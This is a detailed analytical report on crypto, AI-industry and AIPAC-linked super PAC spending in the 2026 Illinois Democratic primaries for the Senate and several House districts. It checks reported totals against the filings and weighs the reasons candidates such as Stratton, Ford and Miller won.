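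Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern, told Axios that wealthy donors will run ads on whatever issue gets them the result they want, which usually isn't the one they care about. It made sense for Fairshake to run ads on other issues, because few Illinois Democrats would have voted against Stratton over the possibility that she would regulate crypto exchanges, and some might have liked her better for it.

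### How much went to Kelly and Krishnamoorthi?

Published accounts disagree most about how much crypto super PACs spent supporting Stratton's rivals. Brown wrote that Fairshake and Protect Progress had spent "millions more" backing Krishnamoorthi and Kelly, but the filings show about $366,000.

Fairshake itself spent nothing to support any candidate, according to Legis1's summary, but Protect Progress did. Protect Progress' *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers February, lists independent expenditures on only three candidates, all in House races: Melissa Bean and Nikki Budzinski in Illinois and Christian Menefee in Texas. The committee's Senate purchases therefore all came in March, the month of the primary. It began March with $2.9 million in the bank, so it could not have spent "millions" on the Senate race without nearly emptying its account or getting another transfer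 from Fairshake.

The purchases after 9 March appear on Follow the Crypto's tracker and in other compilations of the same filings:

| Date in March | For Kelly | For Krishnamoorthi | Against Stratton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th, with production costs | $89,900 | – | – |
| 10th | $244,505 | $28,283 | $90,505 |
| 12th | $1,512 | – | $1,512 |
| 13th | – | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| 14th | – | – | $25,726 |
| Total | $335,917 | $30,183 | $119,643 |

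The American Prospect reported somewhat different figures on election day: $277,000 for Kelly and $163,639 against Stratton, but the same $30,183 for Krishnamoorthi. Late or corrected reports may explain the differences. Under either set of figures, the support was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Some of the money reported as support for Kelly may also have paid for attacks on Stratton. On 10 March, Protect Progress reported one purchase of $90,505 for Kelly and another of the same amount against Stratton. The sums for the two candidates also matched on 12 and 13 March. The simplest explanation is that the committee ran ads that praised Kelly and criticized Stratton, and reported half the cost under each candidate.

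Adding Fairshake's $10,000,409 to the Protect Progress figures gives about $10.1 million against Stratton and $10.5 million in the race overall. Only 3.5 percent of the overall total went to supporting a candidate. Brown may have counted the attacks as support for Stratton's rivals. That is a reasonable description of their purpose, and Weigel (2026), in *Big-spending Democratic PACs see mixed results in Illinois*, also wrote that Fairshake "spent late to help Krishnamoorthi". But if Brown did count them this way, the millions "more" are the same money counted twice.

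### Why Fairshake chose Stratton

Fairshake never explained why it opposed Stratton. Its spokesman told the Washington Examiner that the group does not discuss individual contests or its strategic decisions, and it did not respond to the Associated Press or Axios. After the vote, its spokesman Geoff Vetter said Fairshake was proud to take on "tough fights" and that Illinois had elected more pro-crypto members of Congress, referring to the House races.

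White attributes the spending against Stratton to Elizabeth Warren's endorsement of her, and gives the same explanation for the spending against Katie Porter in 2024. After the primary, DL News asked Stratton's office for her position on digital assets and did not get an immediate reply. For the industry, it was a risk to have a candidate with Warren's support and no record on digital assets win a six-year Senate term.

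Fairshake may also have opposed Stratton because she was deputy to a governor who had signed the state's crypto law seven months earlier and mocked "crypto bros" as he did so. Illinois Future PAC said crypto billionaires were trying to buy seats in Congress to prevent regulation. Nobody at Fairshake confirmed this motive, but it fits the group's stated interest in who writes the rules.

Krishnamoorthi looked safer for the industry. DL News calls him pro-crypto, and an early snapshot of Follow the Crypto's *Illinois* shows $22,000 in contributions to him from four companies or their executives, including Andreessen Horowitz, Coinbase and Solana Labs. That was a tiny share of the $31 million his campaign raised. He denied that he would be beholden to the industry and said he supported rules that prevent fraud while leaving room for innovation, which most crypto companies would also say they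 support.

Protect Progress spent eleven times as much on Kelly as on Krishnamoorthi, which would be odd if Fairshake's network had mainly wanted him in the Senate. The filings fit well with White's view that the industry mostly wants to remove people who might stand up to it and "doesn't seem to care so much about who is installed instead".

### "MAGA-backed crypto PAC"

Stratton's campaign responded by using Fairshake's spending to attack Krishnamoorthi. Her spokeswoman, Allison Janowski, said he had spent a decade taking money from corporate PACs, Trump advisers and ICE contractors and was now hoping "a MAGA-backed crypto PAC will bail out his campaign". The attack hardly depends on voters having an opinion about crypto, because "MAGA-backed" is the part that matters to a Democratic primary voter.

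The label had some basis. Szalinski and Moore cited New York Times reporting that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $11 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump. Andreessen had also donated directly to Krishnamoorthi. But the label simplified Fairshake's funding, since the two men's firm had provided less than a fifth of the money the group raised for 2026.

Axios objected on 4 March that Fairshake was not backing Krishnamoorthi and only targeted candidates it considered unfriendly. That was correct about Fairshake itself, but six days later its sister committee spent $30,183 on ads for him. This small purchase made Stratton's claim slightly easier to defend.

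Better-known Democrats also criticized the spending. At a rally on the Friday before the vote, Warren called Illinois a test of whether super PACs "get to buy the candidate they want". Senator Tammy Duckworth, who had endorsed Stratton, said she worried about replacing Durbin with someone "deeply compromised".

Krishnamoorthi's spokeswoman, Hannah Goss, replied that Stratton was a hypocrite for condemning corporate PAC money when she had accepted nearly $250,000 in corporate contributions, relied on "dark money super PACs", and had help from a group funded by a top ICE contractor. The last accusation repeated one of Fairshake's ads almost exactly. Krishnamoorthi could make a fair point about Stratton's outside money, but a much-criticized super PAC was spending millions on the same argument.

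Kelly presented herself as above the negative campaigning and super PAC spending. Her closing ad showed her pushing over a television playing attack ads, and she urged both opponents to tell their super PACs to "take a hike". But by then, crypto money and donors friendly to Krishnamoorthi were also funding ads supporting her.

### Pritzker's answering money

Stratton could be outraised and still compete because Illinois Future PAC was spending about three times as much as her own campaign. The PAC had spent at least $11.8 million by 10 March and more than $12 million by the eve of the vote, slightly more than the crypto committees. Moore counted over $24 million in outside spending on the race since January, so Pritzker's side and the crypto side together accounted for roughly 90% of it.

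Disclosures available before the vote showed that Pritzker himself had contributed about $5 million. The Chicago Tribune later put his support at more than $10 million. Other members of the Pritzker family also gave, and Laura Ricketts, a co-owner of the Chicago Cubs, gave $250,000.

The PAC used its money differently from Fairshake. Its five broadcast ads for Stratton were mostly positive and focused on her promise to abolish ICE and on Pritzker's endorsement. It did not attack Krishnamoorthi until the last full week of the campaign, when it ran an ad describing him as "for sale" to his donors. The governor's super PAC and Fairshake thus each warned voters about the donors of the candidate it opposed.

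Even with Pritzker's help, Stratton's campaign and Illinois Future PAC together spent a little over $16 million, compared with about $38 million for Krishnamoorthi's campaign and the crypto attacks on Stratton. Federal law also entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to television stations' lowest rates in the weeks before a primary, so each dollar Krishnamoorthi spent on ads in that period bought more airtime than a dollar from either super PAC.

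### The money for Kelly and the Black vote

Kelly and Stratton are both Black women with support on Chicago's South Side and in the south suburbs. Szalinski and Moore wrote that many political insiders believed a stronger Kelly would take votes mainly from Stratton and let Krishnamoorthi win with a plurality. Several groups then spent money to boost Kelly.

The evidence of intent is strongest for two groups with no link to crypto. Indian American Impact endorsed Krishnamoorthi, yet its political arm spent close to $1 million, much of it to promote Kelly and attack Stratton. Progressive Values Illinois, backed by Krishnamoorthi supporters, spent $303,541 on mailers with similar aims. Krishnamoorthi's supporters had little apparent reason to pay to promote Kelly unless they expected her to hurt Stratton more than him.

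The case is weaker for Protect Progress. Its ads for Kelly used clips of Barack Obama praising her and mentioned the Congressional Black Caucus, and outside groups ran Obama ads on Black radio stations. The American Prospect said only that the crypto ads "may" have served to split the vote. A committee that wanted anyone but Stratton could have bought the same ads without considering race. Krishnamoorthi's camp expected to do better with Black voters than people assumed, and he had endorsements from dozens of Black pastors.

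Stratton's campaign was clearly worried about these votes. On the final weekend of the campaign, it announced that the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson had endorsed her before his death in February. His family said a draft ballot had gone out by mistake and that they would not confirm any endorsements.

Whatever the motive, one poll suggests, as a rough guide, that the tactic could have worked. On 23–24 February, Public Policy Polling asked about the race with and without Kelly. Krishnamoorthi led Stratton by two points when Kelly was included, but Stratton led 37 to 32 when she wasn't. This implies that about ten of Kelly's 13 points would have gone to Stratton and three to Krishnamoorthi. In a race that close, a few more points for Kelly could have given Krishnamoorthi the nomination.

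On the final numbers, vote-splitting of this kind could no longer have elected Krishnamoorthi. Stratton beat him by 7.7 points. At the poll's ratio, Kelly would have needed about 14 more points to pull Stratton down to his level, and with nearly 33 percent of the vote, Kelly would then have beaten them both.

There is also little sign that the ads raised Kelly's support much. She had 14 percent in the last Victory Research poll with a quarter of voters undecided, or 18.7 percent of decided voters, and she received 18.3 percent in the primary.

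### Why Stratton won

Stratton received 507,689 votes, Krishnamoorthi 411,150 and Kelly 229,788. Krishnamoorthi carried 53 of the state's 102 counties, including suburban DuPage, Lake and Kane. Stratton carried 47, including Cook County, which contains Chicago. *Stratton Claims Democrat US Senate Nomination, Will Face Tracy in November* (Szalinski, Moore and Schweikert, 2026) noted that she did better than expected in Chicago and many downstate counties.

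A backlash against crypto is the explanation with the least evidence. DL News described the contest as partly a referendum on outside influence, and Stratton certainly campaigned as if voters resented Fairshake. But her rise began before Fairshake's online ads did. In Public Policy Polling's surveys, Krishnamoorthi's lead over her had already shrunk from 11 points to two by late February. She gained another six points in the firm's next poll, just after the ads started, so a backlash may have contributed. But her support rose no further in the poll after that, as Fairshake's spending grew. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, told the Associated Press that people are wary of AI and crypto "but they don't know what to think yet". Stratton's slogan may well have persuaded some late deciders, but if so, Trump's name probably influenced them more than crypto did.

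Immigration is a more plausible explanation. ICE had carried out a large operation in Chicago the previous autumn, and people at Stratton's final rally with Warren told The American Prospect that her opposition to the agency was her biggest attraction. But they were committed supporters, so their views are weak evidence about voters who decided late. All three candidates also opposed ICE in some form. Kelly wanted to dismantle it, and Krishnamoorthi said he would abolish "Trump's ICE", which left open the possibility of keeping the agency in another form. Stratton repeatedly attacked him for having voted the year before to thank ICE agents.

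Weigel gives most of the credit to Pritzker, whose money he calls "decisive in rescuing Stratton, a weak fundraiser". The polls are consistent with that, since Stratton began to rise around January, when Krishnamoorthi's long monopoly on advertising ended. Pritzker's endorsement also gave the ads a message, and he appeared in the one Weigel found most memorable. Representative Yvette Clarke, who chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, accused Pritzker of being "heavy-handed", but it is difficult to see any resulting damage to Stratton in the results.

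The effects of Pritzker's support and of immigration as an issue are hard to separate, because his PAC paid for the ads about Stratton's position on ICE. The downstate results suggest that advertising was not the only factor. Krishnamoorthi kept a clear advantage on television there and visited far more often than either opponent, yet Stratton beat expectations. Her best county in the state was St. Clair, near St. Louis, where she won 54 percent. Most plausibly, Pritzker's money helped a popular message reach undecided voters. Krishnamoorthi had been advertising to those same voters since the previous summer, and most of them had already had plenty of time to choose him.

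## Crypto spending against La Shawn Ford in the 7th District

Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million opposing La Shawn Ford, a state representative who had voted for the Illinois crypto law. Ford won the 7th District nomination anyway, by about three points. The effect of crypto money is harder to judge here than in the Senate race because a pro-Israel super PAC spent twice as much promoting Ford's closest rival during the same weeks.

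### Danny Davis's choice

The 7th District covers downtown Chicago, much of the West Side, part of the South Side and several western suburbs. Danny Davis, 84, announced in July 2025 that he would not seek a 16th term. Ford joined him at the announcement, and Davis said he would support Ford, according to WTTW News' *La Shawn Ford Declares Victory in Race to Replace Danny Davis* (2026). Ford had been in the Illinois House since 2007 and had said he would run only if Davis didn't.

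Thirteen Democrats were on the ballot in March. Melissa Conyears-Ervin, the Chicago city treasurer, had challenged Davis in 2024. Jason Friedman, a real estate executive, raised the most, $2.5 million. The field also included emergency physician Thomas Fisher, union leader Anthony Driver Jr., and activist Kina Collins, who was running for the seat for the fourth time. Ford had raised $495,000, less than Friedman, Fisher or Conyears-Ervin, according to Austin Weekly News (2026).

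Fairshake entered the race because Ford had voted for SB 1797, the bill that became the state's crypto law. *Totally uncoordinated, I'm sure* (Miller, 2026) quotes a mid-February Politico story saying that Fairshake would spend at least $1 million each against Ford and State Senator Robert Peters, who had also voted for the bill. Many other legislators must have voted for it too, since it passed, but Ford and Peters were running for open seats in Congress, which can override state crypto rules.

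Ford's record on AI seems to have mattered less. Capitol Fax's *Catching up with the congressionals* (2026) quotes Fortune as crediting him with supporting state regulation of both AI and crypto. If Fortune meant HB 1806, the ban on AI therapy, his support hardly distinguished him from other legislators, because the bill passed almost unanimously. Heartland Signal's *La Shawn Ford wins Illinois 7th District primary, beating 12 other Democrats* (2026) names pro-AI groups among the outside spenders in the district, but all the Think Big spending that IPM Newsroom counted before the final week went to candidates in the 2nd and 8th Districts.

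### What Fairshake spent, and when

Fairshake attacked Ford earlier than it attacked Stratton:

- By 25 February, it had spent $1,619,692, according to the running total in Fairshake's FEC filing of that date. The filing itself covers a single purchase of mail against Ford, for $38,930.
- By 6 March, the total had reached $1.92 million, an AdImpact estimate that Austin Weekly News reported.
- Between 12 and 14 March, Fairshake spent another $11,928 on text messages, phone messages and graphics, in Follow the Crypto's list of its purchases.
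- The final total was $2,475,780, according to Follow the Crypto's *Illinois House District 7 election*, which mislabels it as general election spending.

Austin Weekly News reported a slightly lower total of $2,464,000 after the vote. The difference is almost exactly the cost of the texts, phone messages and graphics, so the newspaper probably used a count that ended before that spending.

About two-thirds of the money was committed three weeks before the primary. Little of it went to online advertising. Follow the Crypto lists 14 Google ads, which cost between $21,000 and $25,400 in all. Google removed two for breaking its advertising policies, but the tracker does not give the specific reason. Two others from the same batch stopped running the same day without being removed, so the removals may not have reduced Fairshake's advertising much.

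### The ads and the 2014 tax case

Fairshake's campaign consisted mainly of two television ads and at least one mailer. None of its Illinois ads mentioned crypto. Austin Weekly News described one video, which began with Ford's indictment on 17 counts and repeated the number over a handwritten cardboard sign. The narrator then asked what the verdict was and answered, "Ford convicted of tax fraud." A viewer could easily conclude that a jury had convicted him on the 17 counts.

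A federal grand jury did indict Ford on 17 counts in November 2012, eight of bank fraud and nine of giving false information to ShoreBank, a Chicago bank that had failed in 2010. The Department of Justice said he could use his $1 million ShoreBank credit line only to buy and renovate investment property. Prosecutors alleged that he lied to get a $500,000 increase in the line and spent some of the money on himself. Ford pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that prosecutors had charged him because he was a Black elected official, but Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer refused to dismiss the case on that basis, according to Capitol Fax's *Marin* (2014).

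In August 2014 prosecutors agreed to drop all 17 felony counts, and Ford pleaded guilty to a separate misdemeanor. He had overstated the cost of renovating a house by about $23,000, which cut his federal tax for 2007 by $3,782. Pallmeyer sentenced him to six months' probation, and he had to pay a $1,000 fine and restitution. ABC7 Chicago's *LaShawn Ford sentenced to probation* reported that he would also do 100 hours of community service.

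Some of the ad's wording is defensible, since the Associated Press (2014) described the plea as "misdemeanor tax fraud". But the case never went to trial, so there was no verdict. The ad was also misleading because it omitted that prosecutors had dropped every count it mentioned and that the tax offense was a misdemeanor involving less than $4,000. ABC7 Chicago's *Super PACs funding many political ads ahead of Illinois primary election* (2026) likewise reported that the ads implied a conviction for bank fraud.

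Davis overstated the case in Ford's favor when he said, at a press conference with Ford, that the original charge was a lie and that the Justice Department knew it. Prosecutors never publicly explained why they dropped the felony charges, according to the Associated Press' *Rep. Ford To Be Sentenced In Tax Case*. They may have lost confidence in their evidence or simply preferred a certain conviction to a trial.

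### The cease-and-desist letter

On 10 March, a week before the vote, Ford's lawyer, Joseph Reyna, sent Fairshake a letter demanding that it stop distributing "false, misleading, and defamatory statements". He also addressed it to two Chicago television stations that had carried the ad.

Reyna correctly said that Ford had never been tried on, been convicted of or pleaded guilty to 17 felony counts, but the script in Austin Weekly News said only that he was indicted on them, which was also true. Reyna directly disputed other claims, denying that Ford had used his office to hide fraud or had filed a resolution in the legislature to stop colleagues from talking to the press. He told Fairshake to preserve its records for a possible lawsuit and warned that if the ads continued, "actual malice will be inferred". A public official who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning that the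 speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

The letter to the stations had a better chance of working quickly. Federal law bars broadcasters from censoring a candidate's own ads and protects them from defamation suits over what the candidate says. Neither rule covers a super PAC's ads, so a station can refuse them and may be liable for any it airs. Such letters are also routine. The law firm DWT wrote in *What to Do With Cease and Desist Letters About Political Ads* (2010) that stations were asking about such letters more than ever after *Citizens United*.

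Coverage of the dispute includes no public reply from Fairshake or the stations. Fairshake continued its campaign against Ford. It bought the text and phone messages after the date of the letter, and several of its online ads ran through election day.

Ford said Fairshake was punishing him for his vote on the crypto bill, "because I stood up for my people", and called its funding "blood money". He admitted the ads could affect the outcome. He also said that, win or lose, he would look into state legislation on ads that show candidates in a false light.

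### AIPAC's $5 million for Conyears-Ervin

United Democracy Project (UDP), AIPAC's main super PAC, spent $4,968,000 on ads supporting Conyears-Ervin, eight times what her campaign had raised by late February. It spent about $60,000 more against Friedman, according to IPM Newsroom. UDP was openly linked to AIPAC, unlike the committees in other districts that hid their donors.

Ford said he met UDP representatives in January and refused their request that he commit to unconditional aid to Israel. His account of the private meeting is consistent with the candidates' public positions. In a WBEZ survey, Conyears-Ervin supported continued US aid without clearly saying whether she wanted conditions on it, while Ford supported conditions. Seven other candidates were more critical of Israel than Ford, opposing the aid altogether and denouncing AIPAC's support.

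Defeating Ford was probably not UDP's main aim. It reported no large spending against him, and on the eve of the vote The American Prospect relayed reports that AIPAC's allies had narrowed their goal to stopping six candidates, who included Collins but not Ford.

Fairshake wanted Ford to lose and showed no preference among his opponents, while UDP wanted Conyears-Ervin to win. Because Ford and Conyears-Ervin were the two leading candidates, both campaigns threatened Ford's lead over her, Fairshake by turning voters away from him and UDP by winning undecided voters for her. The groups could have had this effect without coordinating, and nothing in the spending records suggests that they did coordinate. Together they spent about $7.4 million, 15 times what Ford had raised by late February.

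### Comfortable or narrow?

Ford won 23.7 percent of the final vote to Conyears-Ervin's 20.5 percent, with Driver third at 11.6 percent. IPM Newsroom wrote that Ford "won comfortably", in a sentence that also covered Stratton. WBEZ's *Ford wins crowded Democratic primary to replace retiring Rep. Danny Davis* (2026) reported that Conyears-Ervin followed "close behind", which is more accurate. Ford's margin was 3,288 votes out of nearly 103,000, so he would have lost if about 1,650 of his voters had chosen Conyears-Ervin.

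Nearly all of that margin came from the suburbs:

| Area | Ford | Conyears-Ervin | Ford's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, with 277 of 299 precincts counted | 14,445 (23.6%) | 14,543 (23.8%) | −98 |
| Oak Park, River Forest and much of Proviso Township | 7,720 (24.4%) | 4,462 (14.1%) | 3,258 |
| Whole district, final | 24,408 (23.7%) | 21,120 (20.5%) | 3,288 |

### Why Ford survived

The American Prospect considered Davis's endorsement of Ford "enough to survive the onslaught", and Ford called it "major". Ford was also ahead before the outside money arrived, leading Conyears-Ervin 23 percent to 15, with 18 percent undecided, in an early January Upswing Research poll of 401 likely voters.

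But Davis had represented both the city and the suburbs, so his endorsement alone does not explain why Ford led by ten points in the suburbs and was tied in the city. Ford's local connections probably mattered as much. His state House district included some of the suburbs, and House Speaker Chris Welch helped him in Proviso Township. Conyears-Ervin had won her office in citywide elections, in which suburban residents could not vote.

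The ads may well have had an effect too. Ford's share in March was almost the same as in the January poll, even though many voters had been undecided, while Conyears-Ervin gained more than five points. About a week before the vote, Ford said his internal polling showed him ahead by at least five points. If these figures are right, his lead fell from eight points to five and then to three. One small public poll and the candidate's own claim are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the ads narrowing Ford's lead without defeating him.

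The divided field probably helped Ford, since eleven other candidates shared 56 percent of the vote. The seven candidates who had rejected both aid to Israel and support from AIPAC together won 42 percent. Their voters had many reasons for choosing them, but a single candidate who won 60 percent of those voters would have beaten Ford. Collins finished second in the suburbs with 14.5 percent, according to Austin Weekly News.

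There is less evidence of a backlash. Someone had put yellow "for sale" signs on many of Conyears-Ervin's pink campaign posters, and The American Prospect thought the message had reached voters. Conyears-Ervin called the idea that a Black woman's vote was for sale "insulting and racist". Friedman also ran an ad linking her to "Trump's MAGA allies", although his own campaign had taken money from AIPAC and UDP donors. These attacks were about AIPAC, so they are weak evidence of how voters felt about crypto. Any backlash also wasn't strong enough to stop Conyears-Ervin from gaining on Ford. Her final share was close to the 22 percent that WBEZ's *U.S. Rep. Danny Davis fends off four challengers to cruise to reelection* (2024) reported from an incomplete count in 2024, when she faced fewer opponents.

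Conyears-Ervin's ethics record is a more convincing part of the explanation. The Chicago Board of Ethics found that she had misused city resources for church events and found probable cause that she had improperly fired two whistleblowers. Yin and Gutowski reported in *La Shawn Ford declares victory in Illinois 7th District primary* that she agreed to pay $30,000 to settle the cases while denying wrongdoing. Another whistleblower filed a complaint against her the autumn before the primary. Fairshake was asking voters to reject Ford as dishonest, and anyone who took that seriously had an obvious reason not to switch to her.

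## AI spending for Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd District

Think Big spent $1.43 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had gone to prison for misusing campaign money. He lost the 2nd District nomination by about 11 points to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner whom neither AI network had backed. Eleven days before the vote, Jobs and Democracy PAC, from the rival network, announced a $1 million campaign against Jackson. The Associated Press reported that the group had spent the money, but the record indicates that it canceled the campaign within two days.

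### Ten candidates for Robin Kelly's seat

The district runs from the South Side lakefront through suburbs such as Harvey and Dolton and downstate to Kankakee and Danville. Robin Kelly had represented it since 2013, when she won the special election to replace Jackson.

Jackson, a son of the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, entered the House in December 1995 and resigned on 21 November 2012. Ballotpedia's *Jesse Jackson Jr* records that the Justice Department charged him in February 2013 with spending about $750,000 of campaign money on personal expenses. He pleaded guilty to fraud and served 17 months of a 30-month prison sentence. He had left Congress during a period of mental illness, and as a candidate he spoke openly about his depression. In the Chicago Sun-Times' *Jackson Jr.'s comeback bid, AIPAC dollars heat up race* (2026), he described his campaign as "unfinished work", meaning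 above all a third Chicago airport, near Peotone.

Miller had sat on the county board since 2018 and had chaired the board of Planned Parenthood of Illinois. She ran as a moderate with expertise in health care. State Senator Robert Peters was the progressive choice, with endorsements from Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. State Senator Willie Preston and Yumeka Brown, a commissioner of the regional water district, were also serious candidates. The other five were the consultant Eric France, the lawyer Patrick Keating, Toni C. Brown, Sidney Moore and Adal Regis, who had worked in Kelly's district office.

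AI was a minor issue in the campaign, but the leading candidates differed on it. The positions in this table come from the Chicago Sun-Times article *As artificial intelligence PAC supports Jesse Jackson Jr., his campaign welcomes AI* (2026), and the fundraising figures come from the Chicago Tribune article *Cook County Commissioner Donna Miller wins Illinois' 2nd District over comeback effort*, by Sheridan, Johnson and Freitag.

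| Candidate | Raised by late February | Largest outside spending | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donna Miller | About $2 million | $4.4 million for her | Wants the US "ahead of the curve", with high ethical standards and "thoughtful federal regulation" |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | $206,000 | $1.43 million for him | Wants the district to be "very first in AI" |
| Robert Peters | $1.1 million | $817,000 against him | Voted to regulate AI; co-chairs a state task force on generative AI |
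| Willie Preston | $138,000 | – | Voted to regulate AI |

The two senators' votes may be weak evidence of their interest in AI, because the only Illinois AI law the Sun-Times describes in any detail, the ban on AI therapy, passed almost unanimously. Peters' work on the task force is better evidence that he took an interest in the subject.

### Why Think Big chose Jackson

Think Big never gave a reason for backing Jackson and did not respond when WBEZ asked about the money. The Chicago Sun-Times attributed the choice to his public support for AI and his lack of any record of opposing it. *Jesse Jackson Jr.’s comeback bid fails in Illinois primary* (2026), a Politico story reposted by Simple News Channel, adds that the group got involved after he had signaled support for the industry "with op-eds and ads". Think Big could therefore have learned his position without contacting him privately.

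Jackson's interest in AI fitted a theme he had pushed for years, connecting a poor district to the global economy. His spokesman, John Digles, said that marginalized communities "cannot miss another key economic shift" and that Jackson wanted AI taught in trade schools and available in hospitals. This message from a Black Democrat on the South Side was useful to Leading the Future, which wants light and mainly federal rules. Peters and Preston had both voted for state rules.

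But Jackson's views on AI don't fully explain the choice. Miller also favored AI development, and her call for thoughtful federal regulation was close to what Leading the Future says it wants. The Cook County Board had never voted on AI regulation, so she had no more of a record of opposing the industry than Jackson did.

The state of the two campaigns probably mattered as well. When Think Big bought its first ads on 13 February, another super PAC had already been advertising for Miller for a week, so an extra million dollars would have made little difference to her. Jackson was famous but short of money. Think Big ended up spending about seven times what his campaign had raised by late February, so if he had won, he would have known that its money made the win possible.

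There were also reasons to doubt that Jackson could win. In a December poll of 400 likely primary voters commissioned by Miller's campaign, 44 percent viewed Jackson favorably and 42 percent unfavorably. Campaigns have an interest in publishing bad numbers for an opponent, but it is still hard to help a candidate with advertising when nearly everyone already has an opinion of him.

### What Think Big bought

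Think Big spent almost all of its money on online advertising. Its first two purchases, in mid-February, totaled $1.11 million. The committee then reported about $6,200 for picture messages to phones and, on 11 March, another $278,000 for digital ads. WBEZ's *Cryptocurrency, AI join in $31 million super PAC blitz* (2026), which reviewed filings up to 12 March, put the total at nearly $1.4 million. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* gives a final figure of $1,430,036, so about $35,000 more was spent in the last days or reported late.

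The ads praised Jackson and did not attack his opponents. Four days before the vote, WBEZ noted that Think Big had "yet to go negative", unlike Fairshake, which was attacking Peters. The New Republic's *In Illinois, a Deluge of Corporate PAC Ads Sold Populism* reported that ads across the state from AI, crypto and AIPAC-linked groups presented their candidates as economic populists. That approach made sense in a heavily Democratic district, where few voters would have chosen a congressman because he was friendly to AI companies.

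Local newspapers and Jackson's opponents described who was funding the AI spending. The Sun-Times reported that Marc Andreessen, a founding backer of Leading the Future, advised President Trump on technology, and that another founding backer, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir, which had contracts with ICE. Peters grouped the AI money with the crypto and AIPAC money and said all three groups were "scared of having an effective progressive champion in this seat".

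### Bobby Rush's restored voice

On 9 March Jackson's own campaign released an ad that used AI to restore the voice of Bobby Rush, who had represented the neighboring 1st District for three decades until 2023. Rush had lost much of his voice to throat cancer. He begins the ad in his weakened natural voice, saying, "Cancer damaged my vocal cords. It didn’t take away my voice." He then endorses Jackson in the restored voice.

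The Sun-Times described a two-minute digital version. A second Politico story, reposted by politicalnewsz1 as *Bobby Rush's voice gets AI boost in Jesse Jackson Jr. campaign ad* (2026), reported that the ad would also run on television. Rush acknowledged the worry about AI in political advertising but said this use was positive. He had consented to it, the ad showed his real voice first, and he had already used the technology in podcasts and broadcast interviews. CBS News' *Democratic Senate candidates engage in last forum* included an outside comment that called the ad a really good use of the technology.

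The ad's timing looked odd because an AI-funded super PAC had already been advertising for Jackson for more than three weeks. The Sun-Times called the ad a "not so subtle nod of AI approval". Jackson's campaign told Politico that the ad had been in the works for months, since before the super PAC became involved, and told the Sun-Times that it had discussed the idea before the super PAC's involvement.

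The campaign is the only source for that order of events, but it is believable. Rush had encouraged Jackson to run, so he was an obvious choice for an ad, and he needed the technology to speak at length. A campaign is free to use AI in its own ads. A legal question would have arisen only if Jackson's staff had planned advertising with Think Big, and nothing in the reporting on the Rush ad suggests that they did.

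### The $1 million campaign against Jackson

The elder Jesse Jackson died in February, and thousands of people, including three former presidents, attended a public memorial service in Chicago on Friday 6 March. Jackson Jr. had stopped campaigning to be with his family. *As South Side congressional race nears end, candidates attend town halls*, by Sheridan in the Chicago Tribune, reported that someone at the service introduced him as the district's next congressman. Representative Maxine Waters of California ended a eulogy by predicting that he would return to the House.

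That same day, Jobs and Democracy PAC filed an FEC report indicating that it would begin $1 million of advertising against him. The Congressional Black Caucus, some of whose members were in Chicago for the services, criticized the PAC for announcing its campaign while the family mourned. The family buried Jackson's father on Saturday. By Sunday, a new filing showed that the PAC was canceling the spending, according to the Politico story on politicalnewsz1.

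The PAC could have started its ads a few days later. It could not have started them that weekend and waited until after the funeral to disclose them, because super PACs had to report spending within 24 hours at that stage of the race. With eleven days left before the vote, its staff may have felt they could not wait, or they may not have checked the date of the service.

Ten days after the cancellation, Brown wrote for the Associated Press that Jackson "faced about $1 million in negative campaign spending" from Jobs and Democracy PAC. CBS News' version of the story, *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in the Illinois primary elections*, described the spending as "mounted" by the PAC. It also corrected Peters' title from state representative to state senator, so an editor had gone over the passage, but it did not mention the cancellation. Other outlets then repeated the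 figure, citing the Associated Press. The American Prospect instead reported that the Caucus had warned the PAC to stay out and the PAC had "pulled back their planned campaign".

The spending records support The American Prospect:

- Transformer's *IL House District 02 Primary*, a page in a tracker that links to the FEC filings, shows $1.43 million from AI super PACs supporting Jackson and nothing opposing him.
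- Citation Needed lists Think Big as the only AI-focused committee that spent money in Illinois. Its total for tech committees in the district is $2.2 million, which Think Big's support for Jackson and Fairshake's attack on Peters account for completely.
- The political consultant Frank Calabrese kept a running tally, which appears in Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat* (2026). It lists six groups as of 11 March, five days after the first filing, and Jobs and Democracy PAC is not among them.
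- WBEZ counted a little over $6.1 million of attack ads in all four Chicago-area House races by 12 March. The attacks that it itemizes, by Fairshake and the AIPAC-linked groups, come to about $5.9 million, which leaves no room for another $1 million.

These counts all draw on FEC filings, so they are not fully independent. But different people compiled the filings separately, and the counts fit the report of a second filing on 8 March. The PAC may have lost some money producing ads that it never ran. There is no good evidence that it spent $1 million, or that voters saw any of its ads.

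The mistake most likely came from the first filing, which stays in the public record after a committee withdraws it. Anyone who added up the notices for the race without checking for corrections would have counted $1 million against Jackson. Jobs and Democracy PAC could have clarified the matter, but it did not respond to the Associated Press.

With the error corrected, Think Big's $2,568,457 is the only spending by AI groups on the Illinois congressional primaries. Adding White's $14.2 million for crypto brings the total for the two industries to just under $17 million, at the bottom of the range of published estimates.

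The episode also shows that the Caucus could easily stop a super PAC that needed its goodwill. Jobs and Democracy PAC belongs to a network that wants Congress to pass AI safeguards, and a public fight with Black Democrats over a funeral would have hurt it more than Jackson's election. The PAC has not confirmed that it stopped for this reason or explained why it opposed Jackson, although Think Big's support for him is the obvious explanation.

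### Affordable Chicago Now's $4.4 million for Miller

Affordable Chicago Now, which had nothing to do with AI, was the largest outside spender in the race. It spent $4.38 million on Miller, three times what Think Big spent on Jackson, and was one of the two committees that AIPAC funded without disclosing it before the vote.

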